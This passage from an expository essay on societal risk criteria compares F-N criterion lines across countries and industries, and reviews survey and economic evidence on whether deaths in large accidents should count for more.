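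Schaerlaekens admits that the cut-off has no clear stated rationale, and offers one from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Under Rescher's rules, a decision maker first ignores wildly unrealistic possibilities, then avoids catastrophes, and only then minimises expected losses. On this view, an accident with more than 1,000 victims is a catastrophe that good planning can avoid, so its exact probability does not matter once it is realistic. The difficulty is then deciding which accidents are realistic. Schaerlaekens accepts this, and would have officials publish which scenarios they leave out of the calculation.

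### Tunnels, ships and Hong Kong

*Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) compared criteria across industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The next table uses formulas from that review and extends the British benchmark of 2001 at slope −1. Each row gives the highest tolerable frequency per year.

| Criterion | Formula | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
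|---|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous goods (1991) | 0.1 / n | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Czech road tunnels | 0.1 / n | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British benchmark for one installation (2001) | 0.01 / n | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Danish road tunnels | 0.4 / n² | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Hong Kong hazardous installations | 0.001 / n | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
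| Flemish industrial sites | 0.01 / n² | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch industrial sites | 0.001 / n² | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits for 100 deaths differ by a factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows, and those for 1,000 deaths by a factor of 100,000. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a port, a tunnel and a chemical plant are different kinds of unit. The clearest comparison is between Hong Kong and the Netherlands, whose lines for industrial sites have the same base point of 0.001 and differ only in slope. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1,000 times lower.

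A steeper line can also be more lenient over most of its range. Denmark's tunnel line has a slope of −2, yet it allows 1 accident with ten or more deaths in 250 years, while Hong Kong's line allows 1 in 10,000 years. The two lines cross at 400 deaths, and the Danish line is stricter only above that number.

The International Maritime Organization's criteria for passenger ships have a slope of −1. In a 2000 study, analysts calculated the height of the lines from the death rate in aviation, which was 5.1 passenger deaths per billion dollars of revenue in the early 1990s. A typical ferry with 1,700 passengers earned $14 million a year from tickets, so at the same rate it would be allowed about 0.07 deaths a year. The analysts assumed that the ship's F-N curve follows the criterion line up to the loss of everyone on board. They then divided 0.07 by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,700, which is about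 8, and rounded the result to 0.01 accidents a year with at least one death.

That is the benchmark at one death. The intolerable limit is ten times higher, at 0.1 / n, and the negligible level is ten times lower, at 0.001 / n. Because of the division by the harmonic sum, the line reflects accidents of every size, unlike a limit calculated from a single accident.

Spouge and Skjong state the slope as an assumption and do not calculate it. The only principle they give for it is that the frequency of large accidents should be inversely related to the number of deaths. They also avoid copying F-N curves from other industries, because they judge that those industries differ too much from ships in how many people one accident can kill.

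They did propose letting the height of the line vary with the size of the ship. On their updated figures, the intolerable limit is 0.016 / n for a cruise ship with 270 passengers and 0.18 / n for one with 4,622. A single limit would be too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones. It might also lead companies to replace one large ship with several small ones, which could kill more people in total.

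### How many people does each line protect?

Trbojevic, a risk consultant who compared European criteria, calculated the exposed population at which a criterion line agrees with the limit on individual risk. The line's limits at 100 or 1,000 deaths do not show how the two interact. He assumed an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and a site whose F-N curve lies along the whole criterion line.

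The British line matches the individual limit of 1 in 100,000 a year when 9,763 people are exposed, because it then allows about 0.098 expected deaths a year. The older Dutch line, 0.001 / n², matches that limit at 163 people. Each societal line is stricter than the individual limit only in communities larger than these. The Dutch line therefore adds a constraint when a few hundred people are near a plant, while the British line does so only when there is a small town.

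The same calculation gives 715 people for Hong Kong and about 1,640 for Flanders. It also gives 715 for the British line if the individual limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, which HSE uses for the public. The British and Dutch figures then differ by a factor of about four instead of 60, although this compares them at different levels of individual risk.

Trbojevic's test is useful for comparing lines, but the populations it gives, 9,763 and 163, also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. If a site has only one possible accident, and it would kill everyone exposed, an individual risk limit of 1 in 100,000 agrees with the British line at 1,000 people and with the Dutch line at ten, which is also the number of deaths at which the Dutch line begins.

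### What the reasons support

Public concern is the reason that comes closest to an argument for a steep slope. Wellock gives this reason for Farmer's line. Spouge and Skjong describe the general belief that one accident with 100 deaths causes more alarm than 100 accidents with one death each, but they add that surveys asking about this directly have not supported giving large accidents more weight.

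A steeper slope depends more on estimates for very large accidents, which are the least reliable, and this weakens the case for choosing one as a precaution. The Dutch line requires the operator of a site that could kill 1,000 people to show that this would happen less than once in a billion years, and no operating record could confirm it. Wellock describes the same problem in the United States, where a debate that began in 1969 about reactors that might fail to shut down led regulatory staff to spell out an informal goal that a major accident should happen no more than once in a million years, and any single accident sequence no more than once in 10 million. Confirming even the 10-million-year figure would have taken generations of experience.

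Calculations did not fill the gap, because estimates varied widely. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine upset at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. When estimates differ this much, a very low limit mostly rewards the more optimistic analyst. Bowen's proposal to ask for more confidence and the Flemish cut-off on deaths address uncertainty more directly than a steep slope does.

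Accident statistics have mainly determined the height of criterion lines. Kinchin used meteorite data and the maritime analysts used aviation data, but the aviation figure was a rate of deaths per dollar, which does not show how accidents of different sizes should compare.

Regulators probably copied one another more than official documents show. The Czech limits for road tunnels are 0.1 / n for intolerable risk and 0.0001 / n for negligible risk, the same as the two British lines of 1991. Spouge and Skjong say that some other countries have adopted British criteria, but they don't trace the Czech case, and the match could be a coincidence because the numbers are round. HSE openly described its own comparisons between ports, roads and railways as "reading across". On the same graph, it also plotted its proposed limit for the refuge on an offshore oil platform, which was less than one breach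 in 1,000 years with 100 people inside. The point fell exactly on the 1991 line for intolerable risk, but HSE warned readers not to make too much of that.

### Which lines are still in use?

Spouge and Skjong concluded in 2015 that there were no widely accepted criteria for societal risk, and that regulators had been moving away from F-N limits or treating them as guidelines. Their review lists no F-N limit for chemical plants in France or Britain. They recommended that the maritime criteria, too, be used only to indicate where cheap improvements might exist.

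HSE's framework still included the British benchmark as a guideline in 2025. In Flanders, Schaerlaekens describes the line and its cut-off as the current test for the larger industrial sites covered by European rules on major accidents. Officials there have also applied the same line to hydrogen and LPG filling stations and to wind turbines, which he criticises because their scale and the alternatives to them are so different. He still sees value in one standard for all sites of the same kind, and compares it to a speed limit, which is the same for a racing driver and a bad one.

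### The Schiphol dispute

The best-known dispute over applying one activity's line to another concerns Schiphol, the airport near Amsterdam. When Dutch authorities applied the industrial criterion to the risk that aircraft pose to people on the ground, the airport exceeded it by a wide margin. The government then decided that the criterion did not apply to Schiphol. In a 2005 overview of Dutch risk policy, the Delft engineer J. K. Vrijling and colleagues treated this as a change of policy and expressed surprise that the airport's economic importance had led to a different level of tolerable risk.

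Schaerlaekens thinks Vrijling and colleagues were wrong to assume that a risk is acceptable or unacceptable in itself. In his view, people choose among alternatives, so the same risk may be unacceptable at a chemical plant, where it is easy to avoid by placing houses further away, and acceptable at an airport that a country cannot easily move or do without. Spouge and Skjong go further and say the result "simply showed that the criteria were inapplicable".

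That conclusion doesn't follow from a large excess over the limit, which could mean either that the criterion doesn't suit airports or that the airport is too dangerous. If officials may declare a criterion inapplicable whenever an important facility fails it, the criterion constrains only unimportant facilities. Schaerlaekens' argument needs an independent reason for treating airports differently.

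Jongejan, whose thesis Vrijling supervised, argues that societal risk criteria are meant to get the most safety for the money, and that people who demand one uniform criterion confuse this efficiency with fairness. In his view, the limit should ideally differ where reducing risk costs much more or much less than average. An economist could estimate that cost for an airport before comparing the airport with any line, much as the maritime analysts set a ship's allowance from its revenue. But this argument justifies only a higher or lower line, not a different slope, because it gives no reason to weigh 100 deaths on the ground in an aircraft crash differently, relative to a single death, from 100 deaths in a chlorine release.

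## Do people want large accidents to count for more?

Farmer's belief that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones is still the usual defence of a steep slope. Researchers have since asked students, rail passengers, officials and safety engineers to choose between the two. Most lay people who answered did not show this greater aversion to large accidents.

### One large accident or several small ones

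Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results of this kind, published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, respondents tended to favour the option with the wider spread of possible deaths. Three showed aversion to catastrophes and three were mixed.

Many of these experiments set a certain loss against a gamble with the same expected deaths. In the best known, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under one programme, 400 people die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Given this version, 78% of people chose the gamble. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff kept the wording about deaths, varied the toll from 100 to 100,000, and found that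 at least 70% chose the gamble every time. F-N graphs count deaths, so the wording about deaths matches them more closely, but the majority preference reverses when the wording changes, which makes it a poor basis for a number in a regulation.

Some of the 13 results have little to do with large accidents. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal shares left everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving it all to the 50 northerners left them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. All but one respondent chose equal shares. The standard deviation of the death toll is slightly higher with equal shares, at 3.00 rather than 2.96, but the difference is too small to notice. The respondents were choosing fairness, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

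The same caution applies to one of the three results on the other side. In 1982, Max Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1 in 100 chance of death. Of the 118 respondents, 100 approved the sacrifice. Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, and 42 of their 53 respondents preferred the gamble. The gamble would probably kill at most two people, so it hardly resembles a disaster.

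Experiments in which the accidents really differ in size are more useful. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) draws on several studies. In one, Slovic's team asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

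Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, studied 87 people in Sweden with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management. Each respondent named the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researchers used that answer in the next question. Repeating this gave a series of death tolls separated by equal steps of disutility. For most respondents, the gaps between successive tolls widened as the toll rose towards 1,000, so each further death added less disutility than the one before. In terms of an F-N line, these respondents had an exponent below 1.

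Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks with between one and 100 possible deaths. Neither group was averse to the larger accidents. From choices about road accidents, he estimated an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths. With that exponent, an accident that kills six people counts as much as 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. An accident that kills 100 would count as much as 48 such accidents, but the road choices covered only one to six deaths a year.

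Officials may view large accidents differently from the public. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, asked Swedish citizens and public administrators to take the role of a policy-maker choosing between safety projects. Members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with single deaths. Among the administrators, roughly 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and 20% had no preference. In a 1991 study, however, 22 senior French administrators showed strong aversion to accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths. They were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking of what a disaster would mean for them as well as for the victims.

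Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found the remaining case of aversion when they asked people about nuclear accidents that could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents focused on how many would die and largely ignored how unlikely the accident was. Rheinberger and Treich contrast this with the road study and suggest that dread and lack of control explain the difference. If so, the aversion is to nuclear power rather than to large death tolls, and a criterion line for chlorine plants or ferries should not reflect it.

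People often give deaths in large accidents no extra weight, or even less weight. One explanation is psychophysical numbing: people react less to each additional death as the total grows. People also tend to overweight small probabilities, which should have made them more averse to large accidents, since a large accident is usually the less probable option. The aversion did not appear despite this tendency, which makes the result somewhat stronger.

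All of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions. Few respondents have ever had to decide for a whole population, and most were told to ignore cost. Most of the questions concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, asked about as many as 200 million and still found that people gave the catastrophe less priority than he thought it deserved, but respondents may be unable to grasp a number that large.

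### Should a death in a rail disaster carry a higher value?

Britain's railways had to decide whether to spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one. Transport economists there use a "value of preventing a fatality", derived from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Setting a higher value for deaths in large accidents would build scale aversion into spending decisions.

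*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how British Rail used two values for preventing a death in 1994. For accidents over which the victim had a good deal of control, such as a fall from a platform, it used the road value of £715,330. Where a risk affected many people who had little control over it, or was already high, it used £2 million, 2.8 times as much. The multiplier came from the judgement of experienced decision makers and covered six factors, including dread, blame, lack of control and catastrophic potential, so nobody could say how much of the extra £1.3 million was for scale.

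London Underground had begun its own research after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. About half of all deaths on the Underground could be expected to occur in accidents that killed ten or more, so whether people wanted large accidents to count for more mattered for its spending. In early 1994 the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran 30 focus groups of six to eight people, all of whom used both the Underground and cars. In these groups, 222 people individually answered the questions about the scale of accidents.

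First, respondents had to say whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but people who consider the two equally bad would also disagree with the statement. The next question separated these groups by asking whether they would use the same money to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years in large accidents or in small ones. In response, 23% chose the large accidents, 46% chose the small ones and 31% called the schemes equally good.

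Respondents who preferred one scheme then said how many small accidents would have to be prevented for the two schemes to be equally good. On average, their answers implied that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that this average was biased. Suppose half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A. The sensible overall ratio is 1, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, whether one calculates the value of A relative to B or of B relative to A. They preferred to give each person's favourite a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compare the average scores. By that method the ratio for large accidents fell from 0.98 to 0.79.

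The ratio may be below 1 partly because some people doubted, in discussion, that money could prevent large accidents, since the cause of each one is unique and hard to predict. A regulator who wants to know how bad an accident is, apart from how easy it is to prevent, therefore cannot treat 0.79 as a direct measure.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that Underground safety deserved a substantial premium over road safety, but that the premium came entirely from control, voluntariness and responsibility. Their ratio for small accidents was 1.51, which the later method reduced to 1.16. They advised London Underground to keep its £2 million value for now, because they thought the road value was too low, and to add nothing for scale.

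Two further studies tested whether a recent disaster would change people's minds. In late 1998, 130 people in England and Wales compared rail with road safety, and 20% thought that the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to give rail priority. The following October, 31 people died in a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Researchers then questioned 150 people in the London commuter area, at least 40% of them regular rail users, and the share who thought so rose only to 23%. The value of preventing a rail death relative to a road death rose from 0.83 to 1.00, and was 1.16 among those who travelled 1,000 miles or more a year by train. So the accident may have made people value rail safety more, but few gave the possibility of large accidents as the reason.

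In 2003 the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board dropped its separate value for large accidents and adopted the road figure throughout. It then commissioned more research, partly to check that decision. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online. Respondents chose between programmes that would each prevent ten deaths over ten years, but from different causes. Whether the victim was to blame mattered far more to them than how many others died. Relative to the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident, a death in a large collision had a value of 1.18 and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11. The figure for an adult trespasser taking a short cut was 0.41, and for a drunk passenger who fell from a platform 0.33.

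Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, writes that all the British studies consistently found no premium for large accidents. That fairly summarizes the policy advice, but 1.18 is a small premium, and it comes from the largest samples. Jones-Lee and Spackman have since come to distrust online surveys. In one from 2007, over 20% of the respondents who compared two injuries rated the injury with no hospital visit as worse than the one with an overnight hospital stay and a longer recovery. But the two 2006 surveys gave very similar results, so the online format probably did not produce the 1.18.

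A more serious objection rests on Michael Spackman's distinction between people as users of a service and people as citizens, made in his part of *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007). A passenger has no selfish reason to care how many others die in the same crash, since the passenger would be dead either way. The same person may care more about the size of accidents as a voter. Criterion lines are a matter for citizens, so evidence about passengers could miss an aversion to large accidents entirely.

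The distinction is sound, but it does not justify the steep slope. The Swedish participants took the role of policy-makers, the students chose for society, and the Underground question was about how a public body should spend its budget. In each case people answered as citizens, and more of them favoured preventing small accidents than preventing large ones.

### What French nuclear staff answered

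Momal's 2014 survey comes closest to supporting Farmer. It estimated b, the parameter in his score that gives extra weight to small probabilities. Momal asked colleagues at IRSN, then the French state's technical institute for nuclear safety, by how much the probability of an accident must fall to divide the risk by 2, 3, 5 and 10. A neutral person, who would halve the probability to halve the risk, has a b of zero, while someone who would divide the probability by four to halve the risk has a b of 0.5. The colleagues answered first for a severe accident with controlled releases of radioactivity, then for a major one comparable to Fukushima.

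He tried the questions on four colleagues in interviews of up to half an hour. Their average b was 0.35 for the severe accident and 0.41 for the major one. He then gave printed questionnaires to two groups who had just heard a 45-minute talk on the cost of nuclear accidents. They had five to ten minutes to answer, and 37 of them replied.

Eleven of the 37, or 30%, gave neutral answers for both accidents. Another eight were neutral about the severe accident only, so about half were neutral about that accident. Six people gave the same non-neutral answers for both accidents, with b between 0.2 and 0.85. The remaining 12 had an average b of 0.4 to 0.45 for the severe accident and 0.6 to 0.75 for the major one. On a criterion line, those averages correspond to slopes of about −1.7 to −1.8 for the severe accident and −2.5 to −4 for the major one, all steeper than Farmer's −1.5.

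These figures may be a poor measure of attitudes to risk. Many respondents felt they were sitting a school test with a right answer, although the instructions said otherwise, and fell back on a formula. Most often they copied the number in the question, which gives a b of zero. Others squared it or multiplied it by ten. Someone who multiplies 20, 30, 50 and 100 by ten has a b of 0.77 on the first question and 0.5 on the last, though only the number in the question has changed. Momal recognised that he could not tell real neutrality from a search for an easy formula, and recommended interviews instead.

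Better interviews would not remove another limit of the questions, which is that they hold the size of the accident fixed and vary only its probability. An engineer might think a death at Fukushima counts for a thousand ordinary deaths, and judge risks by expected disutility. Halving the probability halves the expected disutility, so this engineer answers "2" and is scored as neutral. The survey cannot detect the scale aversion that regulators usually cite. It can detect only the unusual treatment of probabilities that Momal's score measures. His respondents were also nuclear specialists, thinking about the accident their institute exists to prevent.

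### Accidents as signals

Public reactions to disasters are nonetheless real, and Slovic and colleagues offered an explanation that does not rely on the death toll. They argued against models that make the social cost of an accident proportional to N^α (the same form as the N^a behind a criterion line), with α above 1. But they objected to any function of N alone, including one with an exponent of 1.

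People use accidents to judge future risks. They learn little about buses from a crash that kills 20 passengers, because they already know that buses crash. A small leak at an unfamiliar kind of plant may convince them that all such plants are more dangerous than the operators had claimed, and may lead to closures, new rules and lasting distrust. The leak may then do society more harm than the crash, even if it killed nobody. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good example, because it killed no one at the time but led to years of tighter regulation. Slovic and colleagues proposed that analysts drop formulas based on N and work out in detail what events an accident would be likely to set off.

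Spending on train protection, equipment that brakes a train automatically when the driver misses a signal, is easier to understand in this way. Evans compared its costs with its safety benefits, using the official values for deaths and injuries. In 1995 the British government declined to install a full system, whose safety benefits were worth 0.12 of its cost. It later made a simpler system compulsory, with a ratio of 0.18. In the United States, Congress ordered a full system across the network in 2008, after preventable accidents had killed nine people in 2005 and 25 earlier in 2008. The American system's benefits were $674 million and its cost was $13.2 billion, a ratio of 0.05.

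For the American system to break even on safety alone, Congress would have had to value casualties about 27 times as highly as the official figures do. A line of slope −2 gives the same weight to each death in an accident that kills 27 people, but the law is not clear evidence for that slope because it covers accidents of every size. Evans attributes such decisions to the rail industry's conviction that every preventable accident should be prevented, which is especially strong when the victims are blameless and whoever refused the equipment would be blamed. Congress acted on what two accidents had revealed about the railways, whereas giving extra weight to large death tolls in advance would have called for the same equipment years earlier.

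The signal argument is hard to apply because analysts can estimate how many people a chlorine release might kill, but not how newspapers, voters and ministers will interpret it. Large accidents probably send stronger signals on average, so an exponent above 1 could serve as a crude substitute for predicting the reaction. It would give too much weight to large accidents of a familiar kind and too little to small, alarming ones.

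### Which exponent do the answers support?

The rail and Underground ratios can be converted into exponents, because a line of slope −a gives each death in an accident that kills N people a weight of N^(a−1). The conversion requires a value of N for the "large" accident. In the table, N is assumed to be the number of deaths the programme would prevent, with 27 used for the Underground's 25 to 30.

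| Study | Deaths | Weight per death at slope −1.5 | Weight per death at slope −2 | Weight people gave | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, 1994 | 27 | 5.2 | 27 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Rail collision, 2006 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Rail tunnel fire, 2006 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

If respondents imagined a collision with only five deaths, the exponent for 2006 would be 1.10. None of these figures is close to 1.5, and Rheinberger's road estimate of 0.84 is below 1. So for transport accidents with up to a few dozen deaths, an exponent of 1 describes the average answer about as well as a single number can. But respondents disagreed with one another. Nearly a quarter of those in the Underground study wanted to give priority to large accidents, and twice as many wanted the opposite.

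Nobody has measured an exponent of 2 in the general public. A regulator who defends a slope of −2 by public preference, rather than by arguing that large accidents ought to count for more whatever people say in surveys, needs evidence that people value preventing each death in a ten-person accident as much as preventing ten separate deaths. At 1,000 deaths, where the Dutch line is strictest, each death would have to count as much as 1,000 separate deaths. The evidence at that scale is thin and contradictory. Most of the Swedish risk specialists leaned towards an exponent below 1, while the 22 French administrators leaned strongly the other way.

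## Are there good reasons to count a large accident as worse than its deaths?

A regulator could accept the survey evidence and still choose a steep slope, because survey respondents may overlook some of a disaster's harm. Supporters of a steep slope cite damage to communities and institutions, poor estimates for rare events, and the loss of public trust. Opponents reply that each death counts the same, however many other people die in the accident.

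### The case for proportional weight

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes the view, common among economists, that officials should save as many lives as they can with the money they have. Officials who give extra weight to large accidents will sometimes turn down the scheme that saves more people.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two schemes (the numbers are invented). The first would halve the frequency of an accident that kills 100 people, from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, which prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year. The second would rebuild some road junctions and prevent one death a year. At slope −1 the second scheme scores 20 times higher. At slope −2 the first scores 100² × 0.0005 = 5 and the second scores 1, so the government chooses the first. Over 20 years, about 19 more people would die on average than if it had chosen the second,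 and there is a 98% chance that the large accident would not have happened in that time even without the first scheme.

Deaths that come one at a time can also add up to more than those in a large accident. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes a 1985 estimate that past exposure to asbestos would kill as many as 67,000 American workers a year, more than died on the country's roads. These deaths would not appear on an F-N graph because no single accident caused them.

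People who care only about their own survival have no reason to mind how many others die with them, so a cost-benefit analysis that adds up what they would pay for safety treats equal chances of death alike, however many people die at once. But Linnerooth-Buyer notes that this result assumes that people don't mind how they die and that their friends and relatives would pay nothing to save them.

Linnerooth-Buyer also objects to the charge that a government is responsible for the extra deaths if it doesn't first fund the measures that save lives at the lowest cost. Almost all spending could have saved lives somewhere else, so the charge, applied strictly, would count against every programme that doesn't lengthen life. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants governments to do nothing but save lives, but it is weaker when the choice is between two safety schemes, since both exist to prevent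 deaths.

The argument about wasted money is weaker where savings on one kind of safety would not be spent on another. A chemical company that spends less on its storage tanks will not use the savings to rebuild road junctions. The argument is strongest where one organisation pays for both kinds of safety out of one budget, as a railway or an owner of many dams does.

### Harm beyond the deaths

Sometimes it clearly matters who dies together. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together. If each flight has a 1 in a million chance of crashing, separate flights reduce the chance of losing both leaders from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, but nearly double the chance of losing at least one. The expected deaths are the same, but a country can replace one leader much more easily than two.

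In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which risking a larger accident may be preferable. A family of four must fly, and one of the four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-quarters chance that everyone lives and a one-quarter chance that they all die. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

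The harm beyond the deaths themselves depends on what the survivors lose, which need not grow with the number of deaths. If an accident at a gas tank kills all 1,000 residents of a town, the town is lost too, whereas it would survive 1,000 separate deaths over a century. But the accident may cause less grief, because few close relatives are left to mourn.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the argument at a much larger scale. He compares three problems that each have 200 expected deaths: a certainty of 200 deaths, an even chance of 400, and a 1 in a million chance of 200 million. He would deal with the last one first. In his view, losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. This is persuasive, because a country that lost two-thirds of its people might stop functioning. But the argument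 is of little help in comparing ten deaths with 1,000, the range most criterion lines cover.

The comparison with private insurance does not justify giving large accidents extra weight either. A household insures its home because losing it would leave the family so poor that every remaining pound would matter more. A country that loses 100 people in an accident is not in that position. Spackman's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), a report for HSE, found no good reason to drop the normal assumption that institutions are risk-neutral, except where a risk is "systematic" in the economic sense that losses tend to come when the whole economy is doing badly. Spackman did not think that exception applied to the government safety projects he was reviewing.

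### What the extra weight means in money

Høj tested the knock-on argument by working out how much extra harm each slope implies. He valued a death at 7 million Swiss francs. If an accident that kills N people counts as much as N^a single deaths, the harm beyond the deaths themselves is

7 million × (N^a − N)

The next table gives his results for slopes −2 and −3 and the same calculation for Farmer's slope of −1.5. At slope −1 the extra harm is always zero.

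| Deaths | Value of the deaths | Extra harm at −1.5 | Extra harm at −2 | Extra harm at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 million | 151 million | 630 million | 6.9 billion |
| 100 | 700 million | 6.3 billion | 69.3 billion | 7 trillion |
| 1,000 | 7 billion | 214 billion | 7 trillion | 7,000 trillion |

Høj points out that the world produces less than 100 trillion francs a year. At slope −3, an accident with 1,000 deaths would do as much extra harm as losing 70 years of world output. Slope −2 gives a less absurd figure, 7 trillion francs, but that is still about 7% of a year's world output.

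Real disasters do much less damage than that. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes a 1978 estimate that droughts, earthquakes, floods and tropical cyclones together killed about 250,000 people a year and did about $15 billion of damage. Multiplying by five for inflation gives $75 billion, roughly a hundredth of the harm implied by a slope of −2 for a single accident with 1,000 deaths. The comparison is rough because many natural disasters happen in poor countries, where there is less property to destroy, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

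A supporter of slope −2 could answer that the extra weight was never meant to represent money, and that a large accident is morally worse than its deaths alone. The knock-on argument would then no longer support the slope, and the supporter would need another reason for the weight. A regulator who applied slope −2 to accidents with 100 deaths would still pay up to 700 million francs to prevent one expected death, enough to prevent 100 deaths at the ordinary price.

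Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm of large accidents directly instead. Suppose a chlorine release kills 100 people and forces an evacuation and a long factory closure that together cost 2 billion francs. The total harm is 2.7 billion francs, equivalent to 386 single deaths, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. A release that killed only five people but caused the same evacuation and closure would have an exponent of about 3.5. A fire at a remote warehouse that killed 100 people and did little other damage would have an exponent close to 1. No single slope fits all three accidents, because the cost of the evacuation depends on the size of the gas cloud, not the number of deaths.

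Spackman suggested something similar to HSE. Regulators sometimes want to spend much more on a safety measure than the expected reduction in deaths and injuries would justify, and he thought one way to examine such cases was to look closely at all the public spending and other costs that come with a specific hazard. Analysts who estimate these costs directly tend to leave out those they can't measure, such as years of political conflict over a technology, which counts them as zero. But they can at least list the omissions so that readers can argue about them.

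### Uncertainty about rare accidents

Estimates for rare accidents are less reliable than those for common ones, which might seem to justify a steeper line. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2000) argues that experts have made mistakes before and that a rational decision maker should allow for more of them. For outsiders, he says, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk from a complex technology.

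Suppose engineers estimate the frequency of a toxic release at 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that they overlooked a fault that would raise it to 1 in 20,000. The average frequency is then about 1.1 in a million, 11 times their estimate. This is a good reason to use a higher frequency, but the correction is the same whether the release would kill two people or 2,000. Large accidents usually need more correction because they are usually rarer. But a large accident that happens fairly often, such as an airliner crash, leaves records that allow a good estimate, and a steep slope still penalises it.

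Uncertainty can also make a death toll more variable. Linnerooth-Buyer retells an example from Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser about two chemicals that treat the same illness equally well. The first gives each patient a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer each year. The second is probably harmless, but there is a 10% chance that it gives each patient a 1 in 100 chance of cancer each year. With 1,000 patients, either chemical is expected to cause one cancer a year. The standard deviation is about 1.0 for the first chemical and 3.2 for the second, because if the second is harmful, it raises the risk for every patient.

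A scale-averse regulator would therefore prefer the first chemical, but the example doesn't show that the regulator should be scale-averse. Each patient has the same chance of cancer with either chemical. Also, if the second turns out to be harmful, doctors may notice the cancers and stop prescribing it, which would reduce the total number of cancers over several years.

Another possible reason is people's dislike of unknown probabilities, or ambiguity aversion. But Rheinberger and Treich report that experiments on unlikely losses have mostly found the opposite, a preference for the option with unknown probabilities.

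### Trust and control

Linnerooth-Buyer separates two attitudes that people often confuse, a dislike of many deaths from a single cause and a dislike of having everyone's fate depend on one event that nobody in the group controls. She thinks the first is hard to defend morally because it seems to give lives more value when people happen to die together. She finds the second more acceptable, although economists often call it irrational.

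In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Jonathan Wolff quotes a British task force's estimate that an asteroid collision killing 1.5 billion people has a 1 in 250,000 chance of happening each year. At $2 million per death, preventing it would be worth $12 billion a year. The US government was spending $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects near the Earth, and few people complained. Wolff then imagines a new kind of nuclear power with the same chance of killing the same number of people, and doubts that the public would accept it as calmly.

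Since the frequency and the death toll are identical, no slope can explain the different reactions. Wolff's explanation is that people feel they don't have to take the nuclear risk, and that a power station earns money that could pay for safety. If he is right, much of what looks like aversion to large accidents is a reaction to who creates a risk and who profits from it. People would react the same way to a small risk that a company imposes on its neighbours.

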